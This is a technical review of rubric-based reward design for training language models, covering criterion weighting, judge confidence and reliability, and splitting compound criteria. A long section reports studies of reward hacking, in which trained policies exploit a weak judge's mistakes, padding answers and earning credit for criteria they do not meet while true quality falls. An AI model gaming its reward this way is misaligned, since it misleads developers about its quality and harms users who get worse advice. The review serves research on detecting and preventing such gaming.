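In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask one language model to write criteria in five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. They argue that when several roles independently emphasise similar criteria, the repetition may be a sign that those criteria are important. So their method removes only criteria with identical wording.

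They also tested the alternative, in which a language model merged overlapping criteria and removed conflicting ones. Accuracy fell by 5 to 15 points on two benchmarks. The drop is weak evidence about overlap, because the same step removed the conflicting criteria, and the model may have removed useful ones. Merging can also turn two precise requirements into one vague one.

The same model plays all five roles, so their lists are not independent. If it habitually asks for clear language, that criterion will appear in several lists whether or not it matters for the question. In another test, Fu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write ordinary rubrics five times and combined them. The combined rubrics repeated many concerns but reached only 45.1% on JudgeBench, compared with 55.1% for the five roles. The variety of the roles therefore probably helped more than the repetition.

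A developer who believes repetition signals importance can merge duplicate criteria and add their weights. If the criteria are true duplicates, the score stays the same, and anyone reading the rubric can now see how much the requirement counts.

### Weights on sets of criteria

Partial overlap is harder to handle. Suppose criteria A and B largely test the same fact, while C tests something else. Meeting just one of A or B is worth 0.5, but meeting both is worth only 0.6. Meeting C always adds 0.4.

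A weight on each criterion can't express this, but a weight on each set of criteria can. In the example, the set weights are:

- A: 0.5, B: 0.5, C: 0.4
- A and B: 0.6, A and C: 0.9, B and C: 0.9
- A, B and C: 1

With pass-or-fail criteria, an answer's score is the weight given to the set of criteria it meets. The table compares this with two ordinary weightings. The whitened weights are 0.30 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.40 for C, assuming that scores on A and B have a correlation of 0.8, C is uncorrelated with both, and all three vary equally.

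| Criteria met | Equal weights | Whitened weights | Set weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| C only | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A and B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A and C | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| All three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Whitening gives the right score to an answer that meets both A and B, but it does so by lowering both weights for every answer. An answer that meets only A therefore loses credit because of an overlap that didn't raise its score.

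Other ordinary weights can't fix this. If three weights add up to 1, the scores for the three pairs must add up to 2, because each weight appears in two pairs. The weights assigned to the pairs here add up to 2.4. The difference comes from the interaction between A and B, which is 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.4.

The Choquet integral extends set weights to criteria scored on a scale. It works upwards from the lowest score, multiplies each increase by the weight of the set of criteria that reach that level, and adds the results. Suppose an answer scores 1.0 on A, 0.6 on B and 0.2 on C. All three criteria reach 0.2, which contributes 0.2 × 1. Only A and B reach 0.6, which adds 0.4 × 0.6. Only A reaches 1.0, which adds 0.4 × 0.5. The total is 0.64.

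Weights on sets of criteria can also express a joint requirement, by giving a set more weight than the total of its members' separate weights. But in the usual form of the method, meeting another criterion can never lower the score, so that form can't match the physician's ratings in the first section.

The main drawback is the number of weights. A rubric with 11 criteria needs 2,046, one for each set of criteria except the empty set and the full set. Allowing interactions only between pairs reduces this to 66 numbers, and a rubric writer can skip the pairs that don't interact. In the example, the writer only needs to tell the grader to give 0.5 for meeting A or B, another 0.1 for meeting both, and 0.4 for meeting C.

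### Uneven judge confidence

Some developers replace pass-or-fail verdicts with scores that reflect the judge's confidence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the score as the log probability that the judge answers "Yes, the criterion is met" minus the log probability that it answers "No".

For each criterion, the researchers define the reward gain as the average score of answers that meet it minus the average score of answers that don't. A criterion's effective weight is its stated weight times its gain. With Mistral-7B as judge on PointRubric, a dataset with a correct label for every criterion, the gain averaged about 22 with a standard deviation of about 9. Criteria with equal weights therefore had very different effects.

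Pass-or-fail verdicts have the same problem when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose a judge passes 95% of answers that give a precise dose and wrongly passes 5% of those that don't, for a gain of 0.90. On reassuring tone, it passes 80% of answers that are reassuring and 50% of those that aren't, for a gain of 0.30. If each criterion is worth 10 points, meeting the first raises the average score by 9 points and meeting the second raises it by 3.

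To see how uneven gains affect a comparison, write an answer's score on criterion k as:

scoreₖ = aₖ + gₖYₖ + eₖ

Here a is the average score of answers that don't meet the criterion, g is the gain, and Y is 1 if this answer meets it and 0 if not. The residual e is whatever remains. Now take the average score over m equally weighted criteria and subtract answer j's average from answer i's. The a terms cancel. Splitting each gain into the average gain ḡ and a deviation from it gives:

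reward(i) − reward(j) = ḡ(Sᵢ − Sⱼ)/m + Σ(gₖ − ḡ)(Yᵢₖ − Yⱼₖ)/m + Σ(eᵢₖ − eⱼₖ)/m

S is the number of criteria an answer meets. The first term is the base signal, which favours the answer that meets more criteria. The second is the gain imbalance, and the third is the difference in residuals.

For example, suppose three criteria have gains of 10, 4 and 4, with no residuals. Answer i meets the second and third criteria, and answer j meets only the first. The average gain is 6, so the base signal is 6 × 1/3 = 2 in favour of i. The imbalance is (−2 − 2 − 4)/3 = −2.67. The two add up to −0.67, so answer j wins although it meets fewer criteria.

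The imbalance can also favour the better answer. If i met the first two criteria and j met only the third, the imbalance would add 1.33 to i's lead. On PointRubric, Mistral-7B's scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better answer and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

### Why equal gains did not help

Giving every criterion the same gain is the obvious remedy, but it can make rankings less accurate. Fan and colleagues did this with the correct labels, subtracting a from each score and dividing by g. With Mistral-7B, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%.

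Dividing by the gain also divides the residual. If two criteria have typical residuals of 1 and gains of 10 and 2, their residuals become 0.1 and 0.5 after rescaling. The criteria on which the judge separates answers least clearly then add the most noise.

Their rescaling of the scores may also have contributed to the drop. When all the answers in a group met a criterion, or none did, they could not calculate a gain and left that criterion's scores unchanged. The group then mixed criteria that had a gain of 1 with criteria whose raw scores could vary by several points for no good reason. Probabilities between 0 and 1 are less exposed to this problem, and they fell less in every test. RubricHub-6 in the table is a second dataset, whose labels come from AI models.

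| Judge | Dataset | Raw scores: groups ranked correctly (%) | Probabilities: groups ranked correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | PointRubric | 75.30 → 70.26 | 74.58 → 71.70 |
| Mistral-7B | RubricHub-6 | 14.87 → 12.39 | 13.45 → 12.57 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PointRubric | 84.89 → 79.14 | 85.13 → 82.49 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | RubricHub-6 | 36.99 → 21.95 | 36.11 → 30.62 |

Equalising the gains didn't help on either scale. But these tests define the better answer as the one that meets more criteria, so they measure how well a method recovers the correct count and don't test whether that count reflects quality.

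### Limiting extreme scores

Fan and colleagues instead limit how much any criterion can contribute. For each group of answers to a question, their rule works as follows:

1. Put the scores for all answers and criteria in one sorted list.
2. Try every way of splitting the list into a low part and a high part.
3. For each split, add up the distances between the scores and the median of their part, and keep the split with the smallest total.
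4. Raise any score below the low median to that median, and lower any score above the high median to that one.

In the example with gains of 10, 4 and 4, suppose an unmet criterion scores 0. The sorted scores are 0, 0, 0, 4, 4 and 10. The best split comes after the third zero and gives two groups with medians of 0 and 4, so the rule lowers the 10 to 4. Answer i, which meets more criteria, then wins with an average of 2.67 to answer j's 1.33.

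With Mistral-7B, this clipping raised the share of correctly ranked groups from 75.30% to 77.22% on PointRubric and from 14.87% to 16.11% on RubricHub-6. With Qwen3.6-27B, the share rose by 0.5 points on PointRubric and 5.1 points on RubricHub-6. Most of the benefit came from lowering extreme high scores. Of all 1,964 groups, the full rule ranked 1,007 correctly, and a version that clipped only high scores ranked 1,004.

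The difference was larger in training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks with GRPO, using Qwen3.6-27B as judge, and then tested it on WritingBench, which has its own scoring model. The model scored 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training on raw scores, 48.5 with probabilities and 52.2 with clipping, averaged over three runs.

They also tested whether the dataset's official weights help. PointRubric gives "hard" criteria a weight of 3 and "soft" ones a weight of 1, and the test used these weights to define the correct ranking. Switching from equal to official weights improved the ranking in only four of ten settings and made it worse in four. The percentages imply a test set of about 520 groups, so each decline amounted to only two to five groups. Still, it is surprising that the weights used to define the correct ranking did not help more. One explanation is that a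 criterion with a high gain already counts for more than its share, and a high stated weight increases its influence further.

Learned weights can take the gains into account. Fan and colleagues trained a small network on labelled rankings to set the weights from the judge's scores and the type of each criterion. The learned weights beat equal weights in nine of the ten settings, by 0.4 to 5.2 points, and lost by 0.2 points in the other. However, the network needs labelled data and can overfit to it.

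### Importance from pairwise comparisons

A language model can suggest weights without labelled rankings, but it may do this poorly when it has to weight a whole list at once. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for all the weights in one reply, accuracy ranged from 0.9 points lower to 0.8 points higher than with equal weights.

Their own method has a model compare every pair of criteria and choose the one that is more important for the user's request. The model compares each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the method records a preference only if both answers agree. The preferred criterion should then have α times the weight of the other, where α is a fixed ratio such as 3; if there is no clear preference, the two should have equal weight. The method puts these ratios in a matrix and takes the weights from its principal eigenvector, a standard way to find the weights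 that best fit many comparisons. If the comparisons contradict each other too much, the model repeats them once with its earlier reasons in view.

For example, suppose a rubric for "What is the capital of France?" has criteria for the right answer, a heading and a friendly closing. If the model rates the first above each of the others and rates those two equally, a ratio of 3 gives weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. An answer that says only "Paris" scores 0.6, and a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing scores 0.4. With equal weights, the wrong answer would score higher, 0.67 to 0.33.

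But with four minor criteria, the wrong answer could win again, by 4/7 to 3/7. A larger weight ratio would help until someone added more minor criteria. If a wrong answer should never win, the rubric needs a gate like those in the previous section.

The method also doesn't reliably correct for overlap between criteria. The model may rate two overlapping criteria as equally important, which gives them equal weights but doesn't reduce their combined weight.

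With the same criteria and verdicts throughout, the comparison weights improved accuracy on all six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Equal weights (%) | Whitened weights (%) | Comparison weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
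| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 74.4 | 76.2 |

Yang and colleagues chose the ratio and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, so these results are probably somewhat better than a developer would get on new data. In GRPO training, comparison weights also beat equal weights for all three policies tested. On BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities, the leads were 3.3, 2.0 and 2.1 points.

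We should expect only small gains from new weights. They can't change the winner when one answer Pareto-dominates the other, so they matter only for the conflicts that *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* describes. Better weights may not be enough in training either. In one test, covered in a later section, reweighting did not stop answers from getting worse.

### Giving less weight to unreliable verdicts

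A weight can also reflect how much to trust the judge on a criterion. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an anxious user who asks how to handle an interview. One answer is warm and practical, and the other is correct but curt. The judge wrongly credits the curt answer with an empathetic tone, so the curt answer wins 4/5 to 3/5.

Their method asks the judge about each criterion in six different wordings and takes the majority verdict. It then sets the criterion's weight by comparing how divided the six replies are with the judge's errors on about 2,000 labelled examples. A unanimous verdict gets a weight of 1. If the replies split four to two, the weight is roughly the share of labelled examples on which at least a third of the replies were wrong. Finally, the method rescales the weights to add up to 1.

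When a judge rarely makes such errors, the discount is severe. Suppose that share is 12%, and two answers get the same majority verdicts, a pass on one criterion and a failure on another. The first answer's pass is unanimous and its failure is a four-to-two split, so it scores 1/1.12 = 0.89. The second answer's pass is the split verdict and its failure is unanimous, so it scores 0.12/1.12 = 0.11.

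Pan and colleagues report consistent improvements across five benchmarks. Simpler ways of weighting by confidence had mixed results. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as judge, weighting by agreement between repeated samples raised accuracy from 62.5% to 73.1% on the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2 but lowered it from 72.9% to 71.1% on RM-Bench.

*RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) drops unreliable criteria during training and leaves the others' stated weights unchanged. For each question, the policy writes 16 answers, and the judge checks each answer against every criterion five times. A criterion gives a stable signal if the judge passes some answers every time and fails others every time. If the judge's verdict on most answers varies from check to check, the differences between those answers may be noise.

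The method estimates what share of the variation in the average verdicts comes from stable differences between answers. If φ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer, and K is the number of verdicts, that share is:

Kφ ÷ (1 + (K − 1)φ)

With five verdicts, the share reaches one half when φ is 1/6. The method keeps a criterion only if the share is sufficiently likely to be at least one half.

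During training on HealthBench, unstable criteria made up more than 40% of the signal. Dropping them raised the final HealthBench score from 46.2 to 49.7 for a 4-billion-parameter policy and from 69.7 to 74.3 for a 30-billion-parameter one. The comparison policies also learned from averages of five verdicts, so the improvement did not come simply from running the judge more often.

But a stable verdict can still be wrong. A judge that always scores fluent writing as accurate would pass this test. When Yin and colleagues made the judge more consistent by removing randomness from its replies, its agreement with experts was more than 15% lower than in its high-effort reasoning mode.

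Dropping a criterion can also cause false credit if another criterion depends on it. If the judge scores the diagnosis inconsistently but the dose consistently, the method would drop the diagnosis criterion and still reward the dose. Yin and colleagues let developers protect chosen criteria from removal, which would prevent this if the developer knows that the dose depends on the diagnosis.

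## Can training raise a rubric score while the answers get worse?

A judge's mistakes do more harm in training than in a single evaluation, because the policy learns to repeat whatever earned the undeserved points. A rubric can also reward worse answers even when the judge makes no mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and found both.

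### Four training runs and a panel

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B in four runs, two on medical questions and two on science questions. Each question had its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection of rubrics written by language models. The two runs on each subject differed only in the judge that supplied the reward. One used GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger but costs much more to run.

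Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers with the same rubrics and instructions. The panel's verdicts never affected the reward, so the policy could learn to exploit the panel's mistakes only where the training judge shared them.

### Credit for criteria that the answers don't meet

To separate real improvement from exploited mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at new credit, meaning criteria that the training judge credits now but did not credit 25 steps earlier. They define the exploitation rate as:

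exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all new credits

For example, if the training judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points, and all three panel judges reject criteria worth 8 of those points, the rate is 40%. Criteria that only two of the three reject don't count toward the 8.

| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
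| Medicine | Strong | Between 15% and 21% throughout |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | Strong | Between 19% and 28% throughout |

Even the lower rates look high for judges that agreed with the panel's majority on most verdicts about the untrained model's medical answers (82.9% for the weak judge and 92.1% for the strong one). But by the panel's count, those answers earned only about 25% of the available points, and when few criteria deserve credit, wrong credits make up a large share of the total. Suppose the answers meet 25 of every 100 criteria. At its measured error rates, the weak judge would correctly credit about 18 of those 25 and wrongly credit about 10 others, so about 36% of its credits would be wrong. The same calculation gives 18% for the strong judge.

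The strong judge's steady 15% to 21% is therefore about what its ordinary errors would produce, even if the policy weren't gaming it. That doesn't explain the weak judge's rise to 65%. The rise may be partly because the policy ran out of criteria it could genuinely learn to meet, which would make mistakes a larger share of new credit. But the weak judge's score also kept rising after the panel's had stalled, so the policy was still getting credit it didn't deserve.

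The panel still scored the final answers higher than the untrained model's. For the medical policy trained with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as judge, the same policy rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. The weak judge's mistakes therefore stopped the improvement about halfway through training and reversed a little of it, and the training score did not reveal the problem.

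Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in the exploitation rate, from about 39% to about 64%. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between runs, but others have found the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw a stronger judge's score peak and then fall while the training judge's score kept rising. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused the effect by adding a known bias to the judge.

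### How reliable is the panel?

The panel also consists of language models, so its rejections can be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues checked it against about 3,200 expert verdicts in each subject using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights passes and failures equally and reaches 100 for a perfect match. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, which the researchers say is similar to the agreement between human experts. Requiring all three members to agree gave 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, no better than using one of them.

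The strong training judge scored 80.2 and 80.1 on the same test, so it matched the experts about as well as the panel did. Some of the credit it gave but the panel rejected was therefore probably deserved. The result for the weak judge is more reliable, because that judge matched the experts less well (76.3 and 74.5) and its exploitation rate rose during training.

Other evidence suggests that strong judges make different mistakes. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 2,458 human-labelled verdicts about research reports and coding work. The errors of GPT-5.4 and models closely related to the other two panel members overlapped by an average of only 16% on the reports and 21% on the coding. If that also holds for medical answers, all three panel judges would rarely make the same mistake.

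### Three types of mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 credits that the whole panel had rejected. GPT-5.4 read the explanations from both sides and described each mistake in one sentence. A smaller model then sorted these descriptions into three types, each with two subtypes. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type | Subtype | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
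| Partly met | Missing part | 32.9% | Names the drug and its dose | Only the drug |
| Partly met | Incomplete list | 3.1% | Lists three warning signs | Two signs |
| Implied only | Inferred content | 17.9% | Says antibiotics don't work on viruses | "It's a cold, so rest" |
| Implied only | Missing support | 16.6% | Recommends a scan and explains why | The recommendation alone |
| Loose match | Wrong concept | 8.3% | Diagnoses iron deficiency | A diagnosis of anaemia |
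| Loose match | Right topic only | 21.1% | Says to halve the dose in kidney disease | "Kidney disease can affect dosing" |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were similar for both judges and both subjects and hardly changed during training.

The largest subtype is full credit for a two-part criterion when the answer meets only one part, which the grading instructions explicitly prohibited. "Missing support" is nearly the same mistake, since a recommendation and its explanation are also two parts of one criterion. Adding it to the two "partly met" subtypes gives 52.6%, so in about half of all cases the judge gave full credit for part of a requirement. Compound criteria may be very common in these rubrics, so this doesn't prove that they are harder to judge than simple ones.

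### Splitting a compound criterion

Guidelines for rubric writers often recommend splitting compound criteria. For example, *Chasing the Tail* (2025) recommends splitting in two a criterion that requires an answer to identify George Washington as the first US president and mention that he served two terms. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, gave their rubric writers the same rule so that every verdict would be unambiguous.

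Narrower questions seem to help judges. According to *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a judge that receives a compound question often focuses on whichever part stands out most. For coding agents, the paper replaces a general question about correctness with three narrower ones about the task's requirements, the output and signs of errors. Using any one of these questions, the judge was right 75.2% to 76.4% of the time. Averaging the results from all three raised its accuracy to 78.3%.

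Splitting the Washington criterion does no harm, because each fact is worth stating without the other. But some compound criteria cover parts that are useful only together. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for a prescription with both the right drug and the right dose, and a prescription with only one of them is useless. If that criterion is split into two worth 5 points each, a useless prescription can earn 5 points.

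Splitting the criterion can give more undeserved credit than the judge's original mistakes did. If the judge wrongly gives full credit to 30% of half-right prescriptions, the compound criterion gives them 3 points on average. With split criteria, even a perfect judge gives them 5 points every time. Splitting reduces the undeserved credit only if the judge was wrong about more than half of these prescriptions. That can happen during training, because the policy may learn to write half-right answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

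In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) split each HealthBench Professional criterion that requires "all of the following" into its parts, divided its points equally among them, and had the same judge regrade the same answers. The average score in conversations with such a criterion rose by 18.9 points because answers now earned credit for meeting part of a requirement.

Splitting criteria that ask for "at least one of the following" had the opposite effect, lowering scores in the affected conversations by 8.4 points in one test. An answer that gave one of three acceptable options used to get full credit but got only a third after the split. Both "all of" and "at least one of" describe interactions between items, and splitting the criterion removes them. "All of" can mean that the items earn credit only together, while "at least one of" means that a second option adds nothing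 once the answer has given the first.

Splitting joint requirements did not change the ranking of the six models Dixit and Hosseini compared, so it may matter little for a leaderboard. Training is more sensitive to splitting because an answer that meets half of a joint requirement then scores higher than one that meets none. This could help a policy learn a difficult requirement in stages, but it could also teach the policy to meet only half of it. The study did not include training, so it can't show which is more likely.

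Dixit and Hosseini recommend splitting, although they concede that "all of" may be what the rubric's author intended. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, argue that following that rule literally makes the reward worse, and advise using the smallest unit that is still meaningful. This is better advice for joint requirements, but a rubric writer still has to decide which parts have value on their own.

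Splitting a criterion also doesn't guarantee that the judge will check each part properly. Peng and colleagues left criteria that combined several conditions out of their test, and leading models still treated partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion.

Conjunctive grouping can avoid the dilemma, because the judge can check the drug and the dose separately while the 10 points stay together.

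### When the rubric prefers worse answers

For the second problem, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the final policy from the medical run that used the strong judge. The three panel models judged pairs of answers to 500 questions. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

The judges without rubrics also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

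| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

These judges had no rubric for the particular question, but they had general instructions that defined the five qualities. They were to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model, whose answers were much shorter. The 78.4% therefore shows a conflict between the rubrics and a different, reasonable set of priorities. A judge with no guidance might have preferred the untrained model less often.

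The scale for factual correctness is also based on the number of errors, not the share of claims that are wrong. An answer with one or two minor errors gets a 5, and one with three or four gets a 3. If one claim in 20 is wrong, an answer with 20 claims would have one error and score 5, while an answer with 60 would have three and score 3. The lower score is reasonable, because someone who reads three false statements about their health is worse off than someone who reads one.

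In the other three runs, the trained model was also rated lower than the untrained model when judged without rubrics, with GPT-5.4 as the only judge. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. The stronger training judge made the drop smaller but did not prevent it.

The science result may depend on which model judges the answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* made a similar comparison with another policy and two judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 93.6%. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90.3% of pairs, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in only 1.2%.

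The conflict was also weaker on HealthBench's questions. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, leaving out ties, on 33.0% of HealthBench questions the judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric and the untrained model when they didn't, compared with 70.4% of the original questions. They link this to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but that can't be the whole explanation, because even without rubrics the judges preferred the untrained model on only 57% of HealthBench questions, compared with 82% of the original ones. Perhaps the answers had deteriorated less, since training made them only 1.7 times as long on HealthBench, compared with 2.8 times on the original questions.

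### What the rubrics reward

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics have too many criteria about what to include and too few about what to avoid. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria into two groups. Presence criteria give credit for something the answer contains, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain style. Absence criteria require the answer to avoid something, such as false statements or invented details.

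| Criteria | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific statements | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence criteria** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| No factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
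| Other things to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence criteria** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Safety disclaimers improved the most, perhaps because a policy can add the same sentence to almost any medical answer. Gains on presence criteria added about 13.4 percentage points to the total score (0.902 × 14.9), while losses on absence criteria subtracted less than 0.2 (0.086 × 2.0).

Increasing the weight of the existing absence criteria would not have revealed the problem, because they would need about 88% of the total weight for the trained model to score lower than the untrained one. Scores on the criteria against factual errors even rose slightly, although the judges without rubrics rated factual correctness lower. The absence criteria evidently missed most of what those judges disliked, so the rubrics needed different criteria as well as different weights. This calculation also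 can't predict the different answers that a policy trained with other weights would write.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared answers to the same question at different stages of training. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but the share of their claims that were false was unrelated to how many presence criteria they met (−0.01). Meeting absence criteria was unrelated to length. The policy may have earned points by adding material that brought errors with it, but these are only correlations. The researchers did not test this explanation by training a policy on rubrics with a different balance of presence and absence criteria.

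### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Running a panel throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a measure that needs only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each question. They then calculated how likely the same policy was to write those answers without the rubric.

The self-internalization gap is the average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word) without the rubric, minus the average with it. If the averages are −1.2 and −0.9, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without seeing the rubric as it would when seeing it.

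In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. A developer with a weak judge could therefore use the gap to stop training near the right point, which they could never find from the judge's own score.

However, the gap measures progress towards the rubric, so it doesn't show when the rubric rewards worse answers. With the strong judge in medicine, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even though the judges without rubrics rated the final answers below the untrained model's.

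### Interaction or omission?

Only some of these failures involve interactions between requirements. When the judge gives full credit for half of a joint requirement, it ignores an interaction that the rubric writer correctly built into the criterion. The judge misreads the answer when it accepts a hint as a clear statement or matches only the general topic, and it could do this even if the rubric had only one criterion.

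Much of the second problem comes from criteria missing from the rubric. If a false statement does the same harm in every answer, the rubric writer can add a fixed penalty for each one and still score answers by summing points. A fixed penalty also works for material that is useless wherever it appears.

But the value of extra material often depends on the rest of the answer. One more correct fact may improve a three-sentence reply, yet make a full page worse by burying the advice to call an ambulance. No fixed number of points for that fact suits both answers. Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that leave important faults unmentioned, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames additive scoring. Mahmoud and colleagues' ratings can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because a low score for conciseness could reflect either.

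## Is the adding up to blame, or the criteria themselves?

A direct way to separate these explanations is to train on the same criteria and change only how the verdicts combine into a reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports such an experiment. The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical questions and rubrics from RubricHub, using GRPO with ByteDance's Doubao-mini as the judge. They ran most versions three times. The results below are averages for the 4B model unless stated otherwise.

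### Coverage and appropriateness

The researchers used two measures, both graded by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Rubric coverage is the score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria, which physicians wrote for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which physicians wrote to apply across many conversations. These criteria cover whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly. The researchers kept both sets out of training, but the ordinary criteria are the same kind as the policy's training rubrics.

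Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In repeat runs with the 4B model, most of the decline came in the first 50 of 300 steps, when appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9.

One test user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that case. One of them requires that the emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

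Appropriateness is itself a weighted sum, but it has only about two criteria per case, so an answer has few easy points to make up for a missed decision. Adding up points can therefore expose the problem if the criteria are few and important.

### Why a sum favours easy points

Suppose a rubric has three equally weighted criteria. The policy meets the first, a difficult clinical decision, with probability 0.2 and each of the other two with probability 0.9, and the three outcomes are independent. The table shows how fast the expected reward rises as each probability rises.

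| Criterion | Probability | Value under a sum | Value if all three must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard one | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Each easy one | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |

When the criterion scores are added up, an improvement of 0.05 on any criterion raises the expected reward by about 0.017, so the policy gains most by improving on whichever criterion is easiest. If all three criteria must be met to earn the reward, the same improvement adds about 0.04 on the hard criterion and 0.009 on an easy one.

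The researchers present this as an argument about the reward and don't claim to prove what training will do. In the example, the policy would soon run out of easy points, because each easy criterion can rise by only another 0.1. But the medical rubrics have roughly 30 criteria each, and a short answer misses many that it could meet by adding a sentence for each.

Requiring all three criteria also has a drawback. An answer meets them all with probability 0.162, so about 24% of groups of eight answers contain no success and provide no training signal for GRPO.

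### Groups and failure clauses

The researchers' own method, ProRubric, uses conjunctive grouping. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. It rewrites each group as a short paragraph, and the group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which lists faults that cancel the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. The judge then gives one verdict per group. Unlike GEAR, the method doesn't need a graph of dependencies.

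In one training question, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turns its 32 criteria into four groups:

| Group | Points | The answer fails if it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency recognition | 59 | Doesn't recommend urgent evaluation, omits advice on not eating or drinking, or treats the situation as not urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | Lists only harmless causes, doesn't explain how the two pains could be linked, or gives a definite diagnosis |
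| Expected tests | 36 | Doesn't describe the likely tests, or omits CT scans of both areas |
| Clear communication | 20 | Uses unexplained jargon, or doesn't end by repeating the key safety message |

The original criteria that the paper quotes for this case are worth 7 to 10 points each, or 3% to 4% of the total. Grouping raises the penalty for missing the emergency to 59 points, or 25%. But an answer that misses it and satisfies the other three groups still earns 174 of 233 points, or 75%, because ProRubric adds up the group scores, so points from some groups can make up for points lost in another.

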